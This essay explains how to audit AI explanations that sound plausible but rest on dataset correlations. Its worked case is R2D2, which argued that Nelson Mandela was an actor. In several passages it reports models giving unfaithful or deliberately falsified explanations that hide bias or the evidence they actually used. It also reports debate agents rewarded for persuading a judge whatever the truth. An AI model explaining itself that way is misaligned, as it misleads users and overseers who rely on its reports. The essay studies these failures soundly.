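# Plausible but Uninformative Explanations That Rest on Dataset Correlations: How to Detect Them

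## What makes an explanation plausible but uninformative

A plausible but uninformative explanation sounds reasonable but does not help the reader judge a model's output. For example, *Reasoning on Knowledge Graphs with Debate Dynamics* (Hildebrandt, Quintero Serna and colleagues, 2020) presents R2D2, a fact-checking system that supported the claim that Nelson Mandela was an actor by citing his friendship with Naomi Campbell. Such explanations often rest on a pattern in the model's training data. The pattern may be real and the model may really use it, but the reader does not see it. Anyone judging these explanations therefore needs to know roughly what the data look like and what a model learns from them.

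### Knowledge graphs and what models learn from them

R2D2 works on a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Nickel, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) gives the example (Leonard Nimoy, profession, Actor). Many triples form a network, with people, films and places as the points and relations as the links between them. These networks are missing many facts. Freebase, a knowledge graph built largely by volunteers, lacked a place of birth for 71% of the people in it. Link prediction means guessing a missing fact from the facts already in the graph.

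Some guesses follow from a rule. If Nimoy's birthplace is Boston, and Boston is in the United States, then his country of birth is the United States. Where no rule applies, a model can still use what Nickel and colleagues call "softer" patterns, which are not universally true but help with prediction. One of these is homophily, the tendency of connected people or things to resemble each other. Friends often share a profession, and actors from the United States appear more often in American films. (*Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) measures homophily as the share of links that join two entities with the same label.)

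Most methods pick up such patterns through embeddings. An embedding is a list of learned numbers that stands for a person, thing or relation inside the model. *Knowledge Graph Embeddings and Explainable AI* (Bianchi, Rossiello and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual length as 100 to 1,000 numbers. Similar entities get similar lists. Nickel and colleagues illustrate this with lists of two numbers, one for "good actor" and one for "prestigious award". Alec Guinness has 0.9 and 0.2, and the Academy Award has 0.2 and 0.8. The relation "received award" has a weight of 0.9 for pairing a good actor with a prestigious award, and 0.1 for each of the other three pairings. To score the triple (Alec Guinness, received award, Academy Award), the model multiplies the two numbers in each pairing by each other and by the pairing's weight, then adds up the results. The pairing of good actor with prestigious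 award gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648, and the other three add 0.038, for a score of 0.686.

In this toy case, one can infer from the numbers that Guinness probably won because he is a good actor. This is not possible with real embeddings, because their components carry no labels and, as Bianchi and colleagues point out, it is hard to name what any one of them means. In the model that Nickel and colleagues describe, the same list of numbers also represents a person in every triple where that person appears, so what the model learned about someone's job can affect the score of a triple about a friendship.

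A model can learn only the patterns in its training data, which may differ from the patterns in the world. Any pattern in the training data is a dataset correlation, whether or not it holds elsewhere. Nickel and colleagues counted 10,306 male and 7,586 female American actors in Wikipedia, but only 77 male and no female Nigerian actors, although Nigeria had the second-largest film industry in the world. A knowledge graph derived from Wikipedia has the same skew, and a model could learn from it that Nigerian women do not act.

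A shortcut is a dataset correlation that a model uses in place of the evidence the task calls for. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, describe newer systems with the same problem, large language models that exploit correlations which may no longer hold when someone uses the model. Whether a correlation counts as a shortcut depends on the task. For example, the profession of a stranger's friend is a fair basis for a rough guess about the stranger, but poor evidence for checking a fact about them.

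### Plausible, faithful and informative

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, use nearly the same definitions for explanations that language models write about their own answers. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing whether or not the model's answer was correct.

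An explanation has the third virtue, being informative, if it lets a reader judge or predict the output better than without it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) uses this distinction to describe a user study in which participants judged whether an AI's answers to hard science and mathematics problems were right. Half of the answers were wrong. With an explanation that argued for the answer, participants accepted 75% of the right answers, up from 61% without one, but they also accepted about 58% of the wrong ones, up from 53%. The paper calls such explanations "persuasive but not informative". That is a little too strong, since overall accuracy rose from 54% to 58%, though small differences mean little with 25 people per condition. Still, much of the explanations' effect was to make participants more willing to accept answers,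 whether right or wrong.

An explanation can have any one of the three virtues without the other two. Suppose a library has a model that predicts which borrowers will return a book late.

- **Only plausible.** Next to every borrower it flags, the program prints "People with busy lives forget due dates." The staff find this sensible. But the model has no data on how busy anyone is, and the sentence is the same for right and wrong predictions.
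- **Only faithful.** The program prints all 300 numbers that went into the score, and how it combined them. This is a true account of the calculation, and no librarian finds it convincing or can use it.
- **Only informative.** The program prints a meaningless code. Through a fault in the software, the code usually starts with a 7 when the prediction is wrong. A clerk who has noticed this judges the predictions better than before, although the code gives no reason and played no part in the prediction.

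It is a common mistake to conclude that an explanation is faithful because it improves users' performance. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as its supposed reasons, choosing random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights because the nicer-looking ones accompany correct outputs, but the highlights would still be a false account of the model.

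Whether plausibility or faithfulness matters more depends on what is at stake. For Jacovi and Goldberg, the worst case may be a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's reasoning. Agarwal and colleagues give an example where plausibility matters more. A student who asks for the value of 5! wants to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, even if the language model had memorised the answer. They also argue that training favours plausibility, because language models learn from human writing and then from human ratings that reward answers which seem coherent to the rater.

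Plausibility and informativeness also vary from reader to reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, note that technical terms may convince a layperson where a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. For informativeness there is a measure. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked other language models to predict how a model would answer a slightly changed question, with and without its explanation of the original answer. They then divided the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

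(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has closed 30% of the gap to perfect accuracy (9 of 30 points). Across 18 models, explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap. The questions came mostly from tables of structured data, such as patient records. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) instead examined odd behaviour on open-ended prompts, where the models' ordinary explanations did not improve the predictor's accuracy. Explanations from models with extra training in explaining themselves helped weak predictors but misled strong ones.

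The measure that Mayne and colleagues present as a test of faithfulness is safer to read as a test of informativeness, because a false explanation can still improve predictions. If a lender's model bases its decisions on postcode but its explanation cites income, the explanation is false, yet it will improve predictions of the model's decisions wherever rich and poor people live in different postcodes.

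### The three questions of an audit

Many explanations need something they do not show. This is the unstated premise, the fact or regularity that has to be true for the explanation to support its conclusion. An audit has to answer three questions:

1. Does the unstated premise hold in the data, and does it hold outside them?
2. Does the model depend on the facts that the explanation cites?
3. Does the explanation help a reader?

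Whether an explanation is true of the world, whether it describes what the model does, and whether it informs the reader are largely independent questions. Friends may share professions everywhere in the world while the model ignores friendships. Or the explanation may be right that the model relies on friendships to predict professions, but the reader learns nothing because they don't recognize the friend's name.

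The questions also differ in how firmly one can answer them. One can answer the question about the data by counting. Researchers can test the question about the model only indirectly, because nobody can observe its decision process. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these tests rest on different assumptions, so conclusions about faithfulness can change with the task and the model. The answer to the question about the reader holds only for the kind of person who took part in the test.

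### Three ways of failing

Suppose a system displays only the line "Nadia is probably a nurse, because she is a friend of Tom." At least three things can be wrong with this explanation.

**The reader lacks information that is available to the model.** The database lists Tom as a nurse, and friends in it often share a job. The friendship did raise the score, so the explanation is faithful, and the prediction may well be good. But a reader who has never heard of Tom sees no connection. Hildebrandt and colleagues trace the Mandela argument to this kind of gap. The embeddings can contain information about an entity's neighbours that is available to the part of R2D2 that makes the decision, but not to users. Without that information, a reader can't tell a sound argument from a senseless one. Adding that Tom is a nurse is not enough, because the reader also needs to know how often friends in this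 database share a job, and a list of facts about Tom and Nadia will not contain that.

**The reader supplies a sensible premise that the model never used.** A reader who knows that Tom is a nurse reflects that nurses make friends at work and accepts the prediction, but the model used Nadia's sex, and the friendship made no difference. In a hypothetical medical case from Agarwal and colleagues, a language model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and cites white blood cell count and serotonin. A physician finds this reasonable, but the model actually used the day of the week of the appointment. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) found real cases in which explanations hid the influence of social bias or made misleading claims about which evidence had influenced answers to medical questions.

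Readers supply such premises even when nobody is trying to mislead them. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) deleted single sentences from the step-by-step reasoning that two language models wrote for simple arithmetic problems, and checked whether the model then wrote a different sentence at a later point. They then asked 80 people with university degrees to pick, from four earlier sentences, the one whose removal had changed the later one. The participants were right 29% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. In one problem, removing "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" changed the later sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters," although the natural choice is the earlier sentence that states the length of the sprints. A premise that makes sense to the reader is thus weak evidence that the model used it, yet it gives the reader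 less reason to check.

**The explanation is correct about the model, but the regularity belongs only to the dataset.** In this case, the friendship did raise Nadia's score, Tom is a nurse, and friends in the database do share jobs. But most of the friendships in the database came from a hospital's staff directory, and the pattern is far weaker among people in general. The explanation can be informative about the model, because it helps a reader predict how the model will score Tom's other friends, and still mislead the reader about Nadia.

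A model can be confident in a wrong answer that rests on a correlation in its training data. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people and correlated their surnames with attributes such as city of birth. At a correlation strength of 0.9, the surname determined the attribute with 90% probability, and otherwise the attribute was random. They trained language models on these profiles and tested several standard methods for detecting false answers, most of which look for signs of uncertainty. Some worked well without the correlation but performed much worse at a strength of 0.9. Existing models, including GPT-5, were more confident when the subjects of the question and answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles, even when the answer was wrong. The study did not cover explanations, but if a model trained on these profiles gave a person's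 surname as its reason for guessing their birthplace, the explanation would be faithful even though the surname is a poor basis for the guess.

The line about Nadia and Tom is identical in all three cases, so reading it carefully can't distinguish them. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau et al., 2025) scores explanations on grammar, coherence, conciseness and the plausibility of the evidence, among other things. It leaves out fidelity to the model, because fidelity concerns the model's internal workings and the scheme is meant for explanations in general. An explanation with any of the failures above can still score high on a scheme based on the text alone.

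Asking readers how much they trust an explanation does not help much either. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) showed 99 people headlines suggested by a language model, some with explanations that the model had been told to falsify. When rating one at a time, participants trusted the false explanations as much as the others. They placed the false ones lower only when they ranked several responses side by side, which users of a real system can seldom do. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. To tell the three cases apart, an auditor has to examine the database and how the model behaves when its input changes.

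## A worked case: arguing that Nelson Mandela was an actor

The argument about Mandela's friendship with Naomi Campbell came from R2D2 ("Reveal Relations using Debate Dynamics"), a system simple enough that one can trace where the reader can no longer see the evidence. Hildebrandt and colleagues built it for triple classification, which means deciding whether a triple such as (Nelson Mandela, profession, Actor) is true or false. They wanted users to be able to inspect the reasons for a decision and overrule it.

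The design adapts a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, in which AI systems debate a question until a human can decide which gave the more convincing information. In R2D2, a neural network replaces the human judge. The debaters are also neural networks, and their "arguments" are short paths through a knowledge graph. They therefore learn to convince a network, and their training doesn't test whether the arguments would convince a person.

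### How R2D2 works

Both agents start at the subject of the query and move along relations from one entity to the next. The supporting agent looks for paths that make the triple seem true, and the opposing agent looks for paths that make it seem false. Hildebrandt and colleagues illustrate this with the query (Michael Jordan, profession, basketball player). The supporting agent goes from Jordan to the Chicago Bulls and then to the NBA. The opposing agent goes to the film *Space Jam* and then to the genre "children's movie". In the next round, the supporting agent reaches the NBA again through the Washington Wizards, and the opposing agent goes through the Chicago White Sox to Major League Baseball. The judge classifies the triple as true.

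At each step, an agent can follow any relation that leads out of the current entity, or stay where it is. A small network gives each option a probability based on the query and the agent's own earlier steps, and the agent picks one at random according to these probabilities. The other agent's paths don't affect the choice, so the agents don't respond to each other's arguments. The version with the best results used two-step paths and three-round debates, which makes six paths per debate.

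The judge turns each path, together with the relation and object of the query, into a list of numbers *y*. It adds up the six lists and turns the sum into a score *t* between 0 and 1:

t = σ(w · ReLU(W(y₁ + y₂ + … + y₆)))

Here W and w are weights that the judge learns in training, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. R2D2 classifies the triple as true if *t* is above a threshold, which the researchers set to maximise accuracy on a separate set of triples. The judge adds up the lists, so the order of the arguments does not affect *t*. Its input also does not record which agent chose a path.

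To reward the agents, the judge also scores each path on its own, with the same weights but without σ:

s = w · ReLU(W y)

Hildebrandt and colleagues call this the path's classification logit. The supporting agent receives *s* as its reward and the opposing agent receives −*s*. Each agent learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward over the three rounds. The reward does not depend on whether the triple is true, so the supporting agent receives the same reward for raising the score of a false triple as for raising the score of a true one by the same amount.

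A path's own score can also differ from its contribution to the verdict. Suppose W turns one path into 2 and another into −3, and w is 1. Alone, the paths score 2 and 0, because ReLU replaces −3 with 0. Together they score 0, because ReLU replaces 2 − 3 = −1 with 0. The second path therefore lowers the combined score from 2 to 0, even though it scores 0 alone.

The judge learns from triples with a label φ, which is 1 for a true triple and 0 for a false one. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, whose standard form is

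loss = −[φ log t + (1 − φ) log(1 − t)]

For a true triple, the loss is 0.11 if the judge's score is 0.9, and 2.30 if the score is 0.1. The paper misprints this formula, omitting the minus sign and putting 1 − log t where log(1 − t) belongs. A judge trained on the printed version would learn to score true triples low and false ones high, so the software is very unlikely to have used it.

Since a knowledge graph contains only facts its builders took to be true, the researchers had to make the false triples themselves. For each triple in the graph, they replaced the object with another entity that occurs as an object of the same relation, for example one profession with another. This rules out nonsensical triples such as (Nelson Mandela, profession, Chicago). But "false" here means only that the triple is not in the graph, so a profession someone really had could end up among the false examples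 if it is missing from Freebase.

The researchers first trained only the judge, because an untrained judge cannot give the agents useful rewards. They then alternated between training the judge and training the agents. The judge therefore started by learning correlations in the dataset between the untrained agents' paths and true triples, and the agents then learned to find paths that exploit those correlations.

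### What the judge receives and what the user sees

Hildebrandt and colleagues deliberately kept the embedding of the query's subject out of the judge's input. With Mandela's embedding, the judge might have classified the triple directly and ignored the arguments. (The paper's equations leave a gap in this safeguard. If an agent stays at the subject for a step, the subject's embedding reaches the judge as part of the path.)

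However, the judge receives an embedding for every entity on a path. In the argument about Campbell, a user sees two relations and two names after Mandela's, and the query adds "profession" and "Actor". The judge receives 64 numbers for each of these six items, 384 in all. Campbell's 64 numbers can reflect that the graph lists Campbell as an actor, although this fact is not in the argument.

In the basic version of R2D2, this information enters the embeddings as the judge learns to classify triples. If many training paths pass through Campbell and most of them belong to people who really are actors, training will adjust Campbell's embedding so that such paths raise the score for "Actor". A variant called R2D2+ uses fixed embeddings from TransE, an older link prediction method. These already contain information about an entity's neighbours before the judge processes its first argument.

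For the Mandela argument, Hildebrandt and colleagues suggest a premise based on homophily, but they did not test whether the judge used it. The same printed path is compatible with at least three regularities:

- Campbell is an actor, and friends tend to share a profession.
- People who are linked to Campbell in any way are often actors, whatever Campbell's own profession is.
- People whose friendships the graph records are mostly celebrities, and many celebrities act.

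It matters which of these the judge learned. If it learned only that people with recorded friendships are often actors, a friendship with a tennis player would have raised the score as much as the friendship with Campbell did. A user who looks up Campbell's profession and finds "actor" would then have confirmed a premise that had no effect on the score.

### Both sides of the Mandela and Feynman debates

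Hildebrandt and colleagues print the Mandela debate next to one about the physicist Richard Feynman, with one argument from each agent.

| Query | Supporting agent | Opposing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Feynman, nationality, USA | Feynman lived in Queens; Queens is located in the USA | Feynman has the ethnicity "Russian people"; Russian people live in Tajikistan |
| Nelson Mandela, profession, Actor | Mandela has the friend Naomi Campbell; Campbell dated Leonardo DiCaprio | Mandela has the profession lawyer; barrister is a specialisation of lawyer |

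The supporting argument about Feynman relies on the unstated assumption that people who have lived in a country usually have its nationality. Most readers supply this without noticing, and they also know the exceptions, such as immigrants and foreign students. The path is clearly relevant because it ends at the USA, which is what the query is about.

The opposing argument needs the premise that people of Russian ethnicity are usually not American. This may be true of Russians in general, but it is weak evidence about someone who lived in New York, since an American can have Russian ancestors. The step to Tajikistan makes the argument weaker, because Tajikistan is just one country where Russians live, and the argument would also need the premise that Feynman is likely to come from there.

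The argument that Mandela was an actor needs more:

1. Campbell is an actor.
2. Friends in the graph tend to share a profession.
3. Campbell is a fair example of Mandela's friends.

Campbell is better known as a model, so many readers will not fill in the first premise themselves. The third premise is easy to miss, but the supporting agent is rewarded only for how high a path scores, not for choosing a typical friend. If someone has friends in ten professions, such an agent could use the same pattern to argue that the person belongs to any one of them.

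DiCaprio's role in the argument is less clear. The graph already lists Campbell as an actor, so there is no need to infer that she is probably one because DiCaprio is an actor and people often date within their profession. But DiCaprio may be the only person in the argument whom a human reader recognises as an actor, and the reader may be tempted to treat his name as the point of the argument.

The supporting agent could probably have taken a much clearer path of the same length, from Mandela to Naomi Campbell and from there to Actor, unless the researchers had held back the triple (Naomi Campbell, profession, Actor) for testing. This path would have shown the reader the missing fact and, like the Queens path, ended at the object of the query. But the agent's reward does not favor it. If Campbell's embedding already reflects her profession, stating it may add little to the judge's score,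 even though it would help the reader a great deal.

The opposing argument cites Mandela's profession as a lawyer, which does not rule out his also being an actor. It seems better at first sight because the fact directly concerns his profession and a reader needs no special knowledge to follow it. But a knowledge graph can list several professions for the same person. In a quiz in which 44 people judged statements from R2D2's arguments, Hildebrandt and colleagues warned participants that facts which seem to conflict can both be true. A more defensible premise would be that few lawyers in the graph are also actors, but the argument does not give this figure either. The step to "barrister" adds nothing about Mandela, since one could add it to an argument about any lawyer.

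So the easier argument to accept isn't necessarily the sounder one. A reader may accept the lawyer argument because of a premise that is false as a general rule, and reject the Campbell argument even though the regularity behind it may well hold in the data.

Hildebrandt and colleagues do not report how the judge classified the Mandela triple, so the example is not evidence that R2D2 got it wrong. Even if the printed arguments were perfectly clear, they would be only a small part of the basis for a classification. A full debate contains six paths. Because the agents choose their steps partly at random, the researchers ran 50 debates per triple in the classification tests and averaged the scores, which makes 300 paths per triple, many of them presumably repeats.

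### Accuracy and the silenced-agent test

The main test used FB15k-237, a benchmark drawn from Freebase with 14,541 entities and 310,116 triples. The test set contained one false triple for each true one, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. R2D2 reached 0.751, against 0.739 for DistMult, the best of the five embedding methods compared. R2D2+ reached 0.764. On WN18RR, a graph of relations between word meanings, R2D2 did worse than DistMult, at 0.726 against 0.804, and only R2D2+ matched it. *Debate Dynamics for Human-comprehensible Fact-checking on Knowledge Graphs* (Hildebrandt, Quintero Serna and colleagues, 2020), a companion workshop paper, reports 82.4% for an early version on five relations, including profession and nationality.

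Adding visible arguments didn't reduce accuracy on FB15k-237, but these results don't show that the arguments are good. DistMult is almost as accurate without giving any reasons, and a judge could get three quarters of the triples right by using regularities that no reader could reconstruct from the paths.

Hildebrandt and colleagues also tested whether the arguments affect the judge's decisions. They trained R2D2 with both agents, then discarded one agent's arguments during testing on FB15k-237. With only the supporting agent's arguments, the judge classified 18.8% more triples as true. With only the opposing agent's arguments, it classified 70.2% fewer as true. If the full system accepts half of all triples, it would accept about 59% with only the supporting arguments and about 15% with only the opposing ones.

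The arguments change the judge's output in the intended directions. This is an advantage over explanations added after a prediction, which may have nothing to do with how the model reached it. The sizes of the shifts are harder to interpret because the judge had learned to classify sums of six paths but received sums of three in this test. Part of the change may come from the unfamiliar input.

The test does not show that the arguments are good reasons. If some quirk of the data made any path ending at a film festival raise the judge's score, the supporting agent would learn to walk to film festivals, and removing its arguments would reduce the number of positive classifications, just as in the actual test. The result supports only what Hildebrandt and colleagues conclude, that the agents learn to find what the judge "considers as evidence".

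The test also doesn't establish anything about a single argument, because it removes all of an agent's paths at once and counts classifications over the whole test set. The path through Campbell might have been decisive for Mandela's score or made no difference to it. To find out, one would have to remove that path, or the friendship itself, and run the same query again.

### Why some arguments make no sense

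Hildebrandt and colleagues read R2D2's arguments and found most of them reasonable, but they also "quite often" found arguments that made no intuitive sense, though they did not count these. They offer three possible causes, all conjectures.

One possible explanation for the strange arguments is that good evidence for a false position is hard to find. In every debate, one agent has to argue for the wrong side, and it must submit three paths however poor its options are. This would explain the Tajikistan argument, since Feynman was American. If this were the main cause, most of the strange arguments should come from the agent on the wrong side, which one could check by counting how many come from each side.

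They also noticed that most of the relevant information is often in the first step of a path, while later steps seem irrelevant. For example, their quiz included an argument about whether Margaret Thatcher was a Methodist. Its first step was that she had held a government position in the United Kingdom, and its second was that an X-Men film was released there. The researchers suspect that the judge ignores later steps, so the agents get no useful reward for choosing them well. DiCaprio, Tajikistan and the barrister could all be irrelevant steps of this kind. If so, the second half of these explanations is unfaithful, because it cites facts that had no effect on the score.

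The last cause, which the Mandela example illustrates, is context hidden in the embeddings. Unlike with the other causes, the argument may be good evidence once someone adds the missing context. More context would not strengthen a weak argument for a false claim, and a padded argument improves if the reader ignores its second step.

The Mandela argument could suffer from all three problems. Campbell may be the best evidence the agent could find for a weak case, DiCaprio may be padding, and the reader is not given Campbell's profession. The printed path cannot show how much each problem contributed.

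### Later debates over knowledge graphs

Newer systems replace R2D2's path-finding agents with large language models, which can write their arguments in sentences. The closest successor, *DARE* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), checks claims against DBpedia, a knowledge graph derived from Wikipedia. A language model first selects relevant triples about the entities in the claim. It then writes one argument that these triples support the claim and a separate one that they refute it, and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. If the two confidences differ by at least 0.5, the model compares the arguments and gives a verdict. Otherwise, the system retrieves triples about the entities it has just found and repeats the process, for up to five rounds.

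One of their examples is the claim that Aaron Boogaard was from Canada, where one of the languages is French. In the first round, the system finds only that Boogaard was born in Canada, and the confidences are 0.55 for the claim and 0.45 against it. In the second round, it finds that French is a language of Canada, and the confidences change to 0.95 for and 0.10 against.

This partly solves the problem of weak arguments for false positions. The opposing side still has to produce an argument, but the low confidence marks it as weak. Both sides also work from the same triples, so neither can win by leaving out the other's evidence, as an R2D2 agent can when it picks one friend out of many. On FactKG, a benchmark of claims about DBpedia, DARE was right 88.12% of the time. When Li and colleagues had the model assess the evidence from one side only, accuracy fell by 24.92 points because the model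 accepted too many claims. They measured only accuracy, not whether reading the arguments helps people judge the claims.

*Debate on Graph* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2024) addresses irrelevant later steps, among other problems, in a system that answers questions instead of checking facts. After the system retrieves each triple, a language model tries to answer the question. If it can't, three copies of the model with different roles use the triple to simplify the question. For example, once the system has found that Joe Anderson appeared in *High Life*, "In what year was the movie Joe Anderson starring in released?" becomes "When did High Life release?" Each step then has a visible purpose, unlike the mention of DiCaprio in the Mandela argument. But the three copies only refine the question and don't argue for or against an answer.

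Liu, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Debate over Mixed-knowledge*, use another kind of debate, in which one agent answers from a knowledge graph, another answers from Wikipedia articles, and a judge combines their answers. On 200 questions about facts that were missing from the graph or out of date, the system got 84.5% right, compared with 51% for the same language model reasoning step by step without a graph. A second source could help with an argument like Campbell's if an article mentions an acting career that the displayed path does not.

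The hidden context remains, but it moves from the judge's embeddings to what the language model absorbed in training. Both question-answering systems fall back on the model's own knowledge when their search fails. Liu and colleagues keep a running record of each sub-question and its answers, but the format they give doesn't record whether an answer came from retrieved evidence or from this fallback. The model's own knowledge can also affect the answer when the search succeeds. Ma and colleagues warn that a model may focus on one name in a long path and fill in the rest from memory, producing reasonable-sounding but wrong answers. That knowledge is considerable. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, ChatGPT judged 68% of the FactKG claims correctly without seeing any evidence from the graph. If a language model accepted the Campbell argument because it remembered Campbell's film roles, a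 user who saw only the triples would be no better off than a user of R2D2.

A language model could write out the missing premises. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) does this for enthymemes, arguments that leave a premise unsaid. The model receives a premise and a claim and generates one, two or three intermediate steps that connect them. For the Mandela argument, it might write that Campbell is an actor and that friends often share a profession. The argument would then make sense to the reader, but the model would have written those steps to connect the premise to the claim, without access to R2D2's judge or the friendships in FB15k-237.

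## Step one: write out the unstated premise and test it against the data

The place to start is the premise that the explanation leaves out. Testing it takes the training data and some arithmetic, and needs no access to the model:

1. Restate the explanation as a general claim: "entities with feature X tend to have property Y".
2. List the facts that the claim needs in order to apply to this case, and look them up.
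3. Count the entities in the training data that have X, and work out what share of them have Y.
4. Compare this share with the base rate, which is the share of all comparable entities that have Y.
5. Ask whether the pattern also holds where people will use the prediction.

For the Mandela argument, the premise could be "people with a friend who is an actor tend to be actors". It applies to Mandela only if Campbell is an actor, so the auditor looks up her profession in the training data. If the data doesn't list her as an actor, the model probably relied on something else, and the auditor has to write a different premise.

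The count should exclude the fact under audit, since otherwise that fact would serve as evidence for itself. Knowledge graphs are missing many facts, so a person with no listed profession is not a counterexample. It is safer to count only people with at least one listed profession.

### Choosing a premise

Most explanations, like the path through Campbell, fit more than one premise, and an auditor should check each one against the data. Suppose 20% of everyone in the data are actors, compared with 60% of people with an actor friend and 55% of people with any recorded friend. The friend's profession then adds only five percentage points, and most of the gap between 20% and 60% arises because the graph records friendships mostly for celebrities.

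A narrow premise leaves few cases to test it on. If the data list five friends of Campbell and three are actors, the rate is again 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%.

Still, a narrow premise may be closer to what the model learned. In *Effects of Locality and Rule Language on Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Galárraga (2023) sorted facts by whether an embedding model accepted or rejected them, then used a program to search for rules that reproduced the split. Some rules were general, such as "people speak the official language of their birthplace". Others named a particular entity, such as "people with US nationality speak English". On FB15k-237, the Freebase benchmark used to test R2D2, general rules reproduced the classifications of an embedding model called ComplEx with a score of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Allowing rules with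 named entities raised the score to 0.93.

Rules like these are a good way to write down a premise because each has a measured precision, the share of its predictions that are correct. One of the rules for ComplEx was that authors are male, which few people would have thought to write down. But the search also produces a lot of noise. For another model, TransE, the number of rules rose from about 1,000 to 193,000 when they could name entities. The rules also don't show causality, as Galárraga points out. A rule can agree with a model's verdicts even if the model never used it.

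### Comparing with the base rate

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 people, each with one named friend, and 60% of the actors have a friend who is an actor, compared with 10% of everyone else.

| | Friend is an actor | Friend is not an actor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Others | 80 | 720 | 800 |

Of the 200 people with an actor friend, 120 are actors. Learning about the friendship therefore raises the probability that someone is an actor from 20% to 60%.

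Now suppose that only 1% of people are actors and the other two percentages stay the same. Bayes' theorem gives

P(actor, given an actor friend) = (0.6 × 0.01) ÷ (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.006 ÷ 0.105 ≈ 5.7%

The friendship still makes the person almost six times as likely to be an actor, but the prediction "actor" would be wrong about 94% of the time. A reader who sees only the friendship can't tell which of these two situations applies.

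The example treats the person as typical of the people in the count and ignores everything else known about that person, such as that Mandela was a lawyer and a president. It also assumes that the 60% and the 10% stay the same when actors become rarer. This is a strong assumption, because in the second case 10.5% of the named friends are actors although only 1% of people are. That is realistic only if people name actors as friends far more often than anyone else, perhaps because actors are famous.

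The assumption most likely to fail is that nobody picked the friend for being an actor. R2D2's supporting agent has a strong incentive to pick a friend for that reason. Suppose 20% of the people in the data are actors, everyone has ten friends, and 30% of an actor's friends are actors, compared with 10% of other people's. If a randomly chosen friend is an actor, the probability that the person is an actor rises from 20% to 43%. But if friends' professions are independent of each other, an agent that can search all ten friends will find at least one actor for 97% of actors and 65% of everyone else. Finding one then raises the probability to only 27%. So the auditor also needs to know how many friends the agent could choose from.

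### Measuring homophily

The simplest measure of homophily, the share of links that join two people with the same label, is misleading here. In the first dataset, 84% of friendships join two actors or two non-actors. In the second, where 1% of people are actors, the share is 89.7%, even though a friendship is much weaker evidence there. Most of these matches occur because nearly everyone is a non-actor.

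The assortativity coefficient corrects for such chance matches. Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, defines it as

r = (Σ eᵢᵢ − Σ aᵢbᵢ) ÷ (1 − Σ aᵢbᵢ)

Here eᵢᵢ is the share of links that join two entities of type i, aᵢ is the share that start at type i, and bᵢ is the share that end there. The sum of aᵢbᵢ is the share of same-type links expected if entities were linked at random. The coefficient is 0 for random mixing and 1 if every link joins two entities of the same type. It is negative if links join entities of different types more often than expected by chance.

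In the first dataset, the expected share is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so r = (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. In the second, the expected share is 0.887 and r is about 0.09. For comparison, Newman calculates an r of 0.621 for mixing by race among heterosexual partners in San Francisco in 1992, with a standard error of about 0.014.

The coefficient assumes that each entity has one type, but a knowledge graph can list several professions for one person. Calculating it for one profession at a time, as "actor" against "not actor", avoids this problem. This also helps when a single number for the whole network hides large differences within it. For example, actors might mostly befriend actors while lawyers avoid other lawyers. *Multiscale mixing patterns in networks* (2017) gives five networks of 40 points and 160 links that all have a coefficient of 0 but very different local patterns. Fairness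 measures for link prediction have a similar weakness. *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* (Mattos, Lina and Silva, 2026) shows that comparing predicted links within groups to those between groups can hide disparities among subgroups.

### Does the pattern hold outside the data?

It is reasonable to believe that friends in general often share a profession. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) finds homophily in every type of relationship, including marriage, friendship and work. Race and ethnicity create the strongest divides, followed in roughly this order by age, religion, education, occupation and gender.

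An auditor can't infer from this ranking how often an actor's friend is also an actor. Small, Perry and colleagues (2021) stress in a chapter on the research that followed that homophily means a higher probability of connection between similar people, not similarity itself. The difference matters for rare professions. If 1% of people are actors, and an actor is ten times as likely to befriend any given actor as any given non-actor, then about 91% of an actor's friends still aren't actors.

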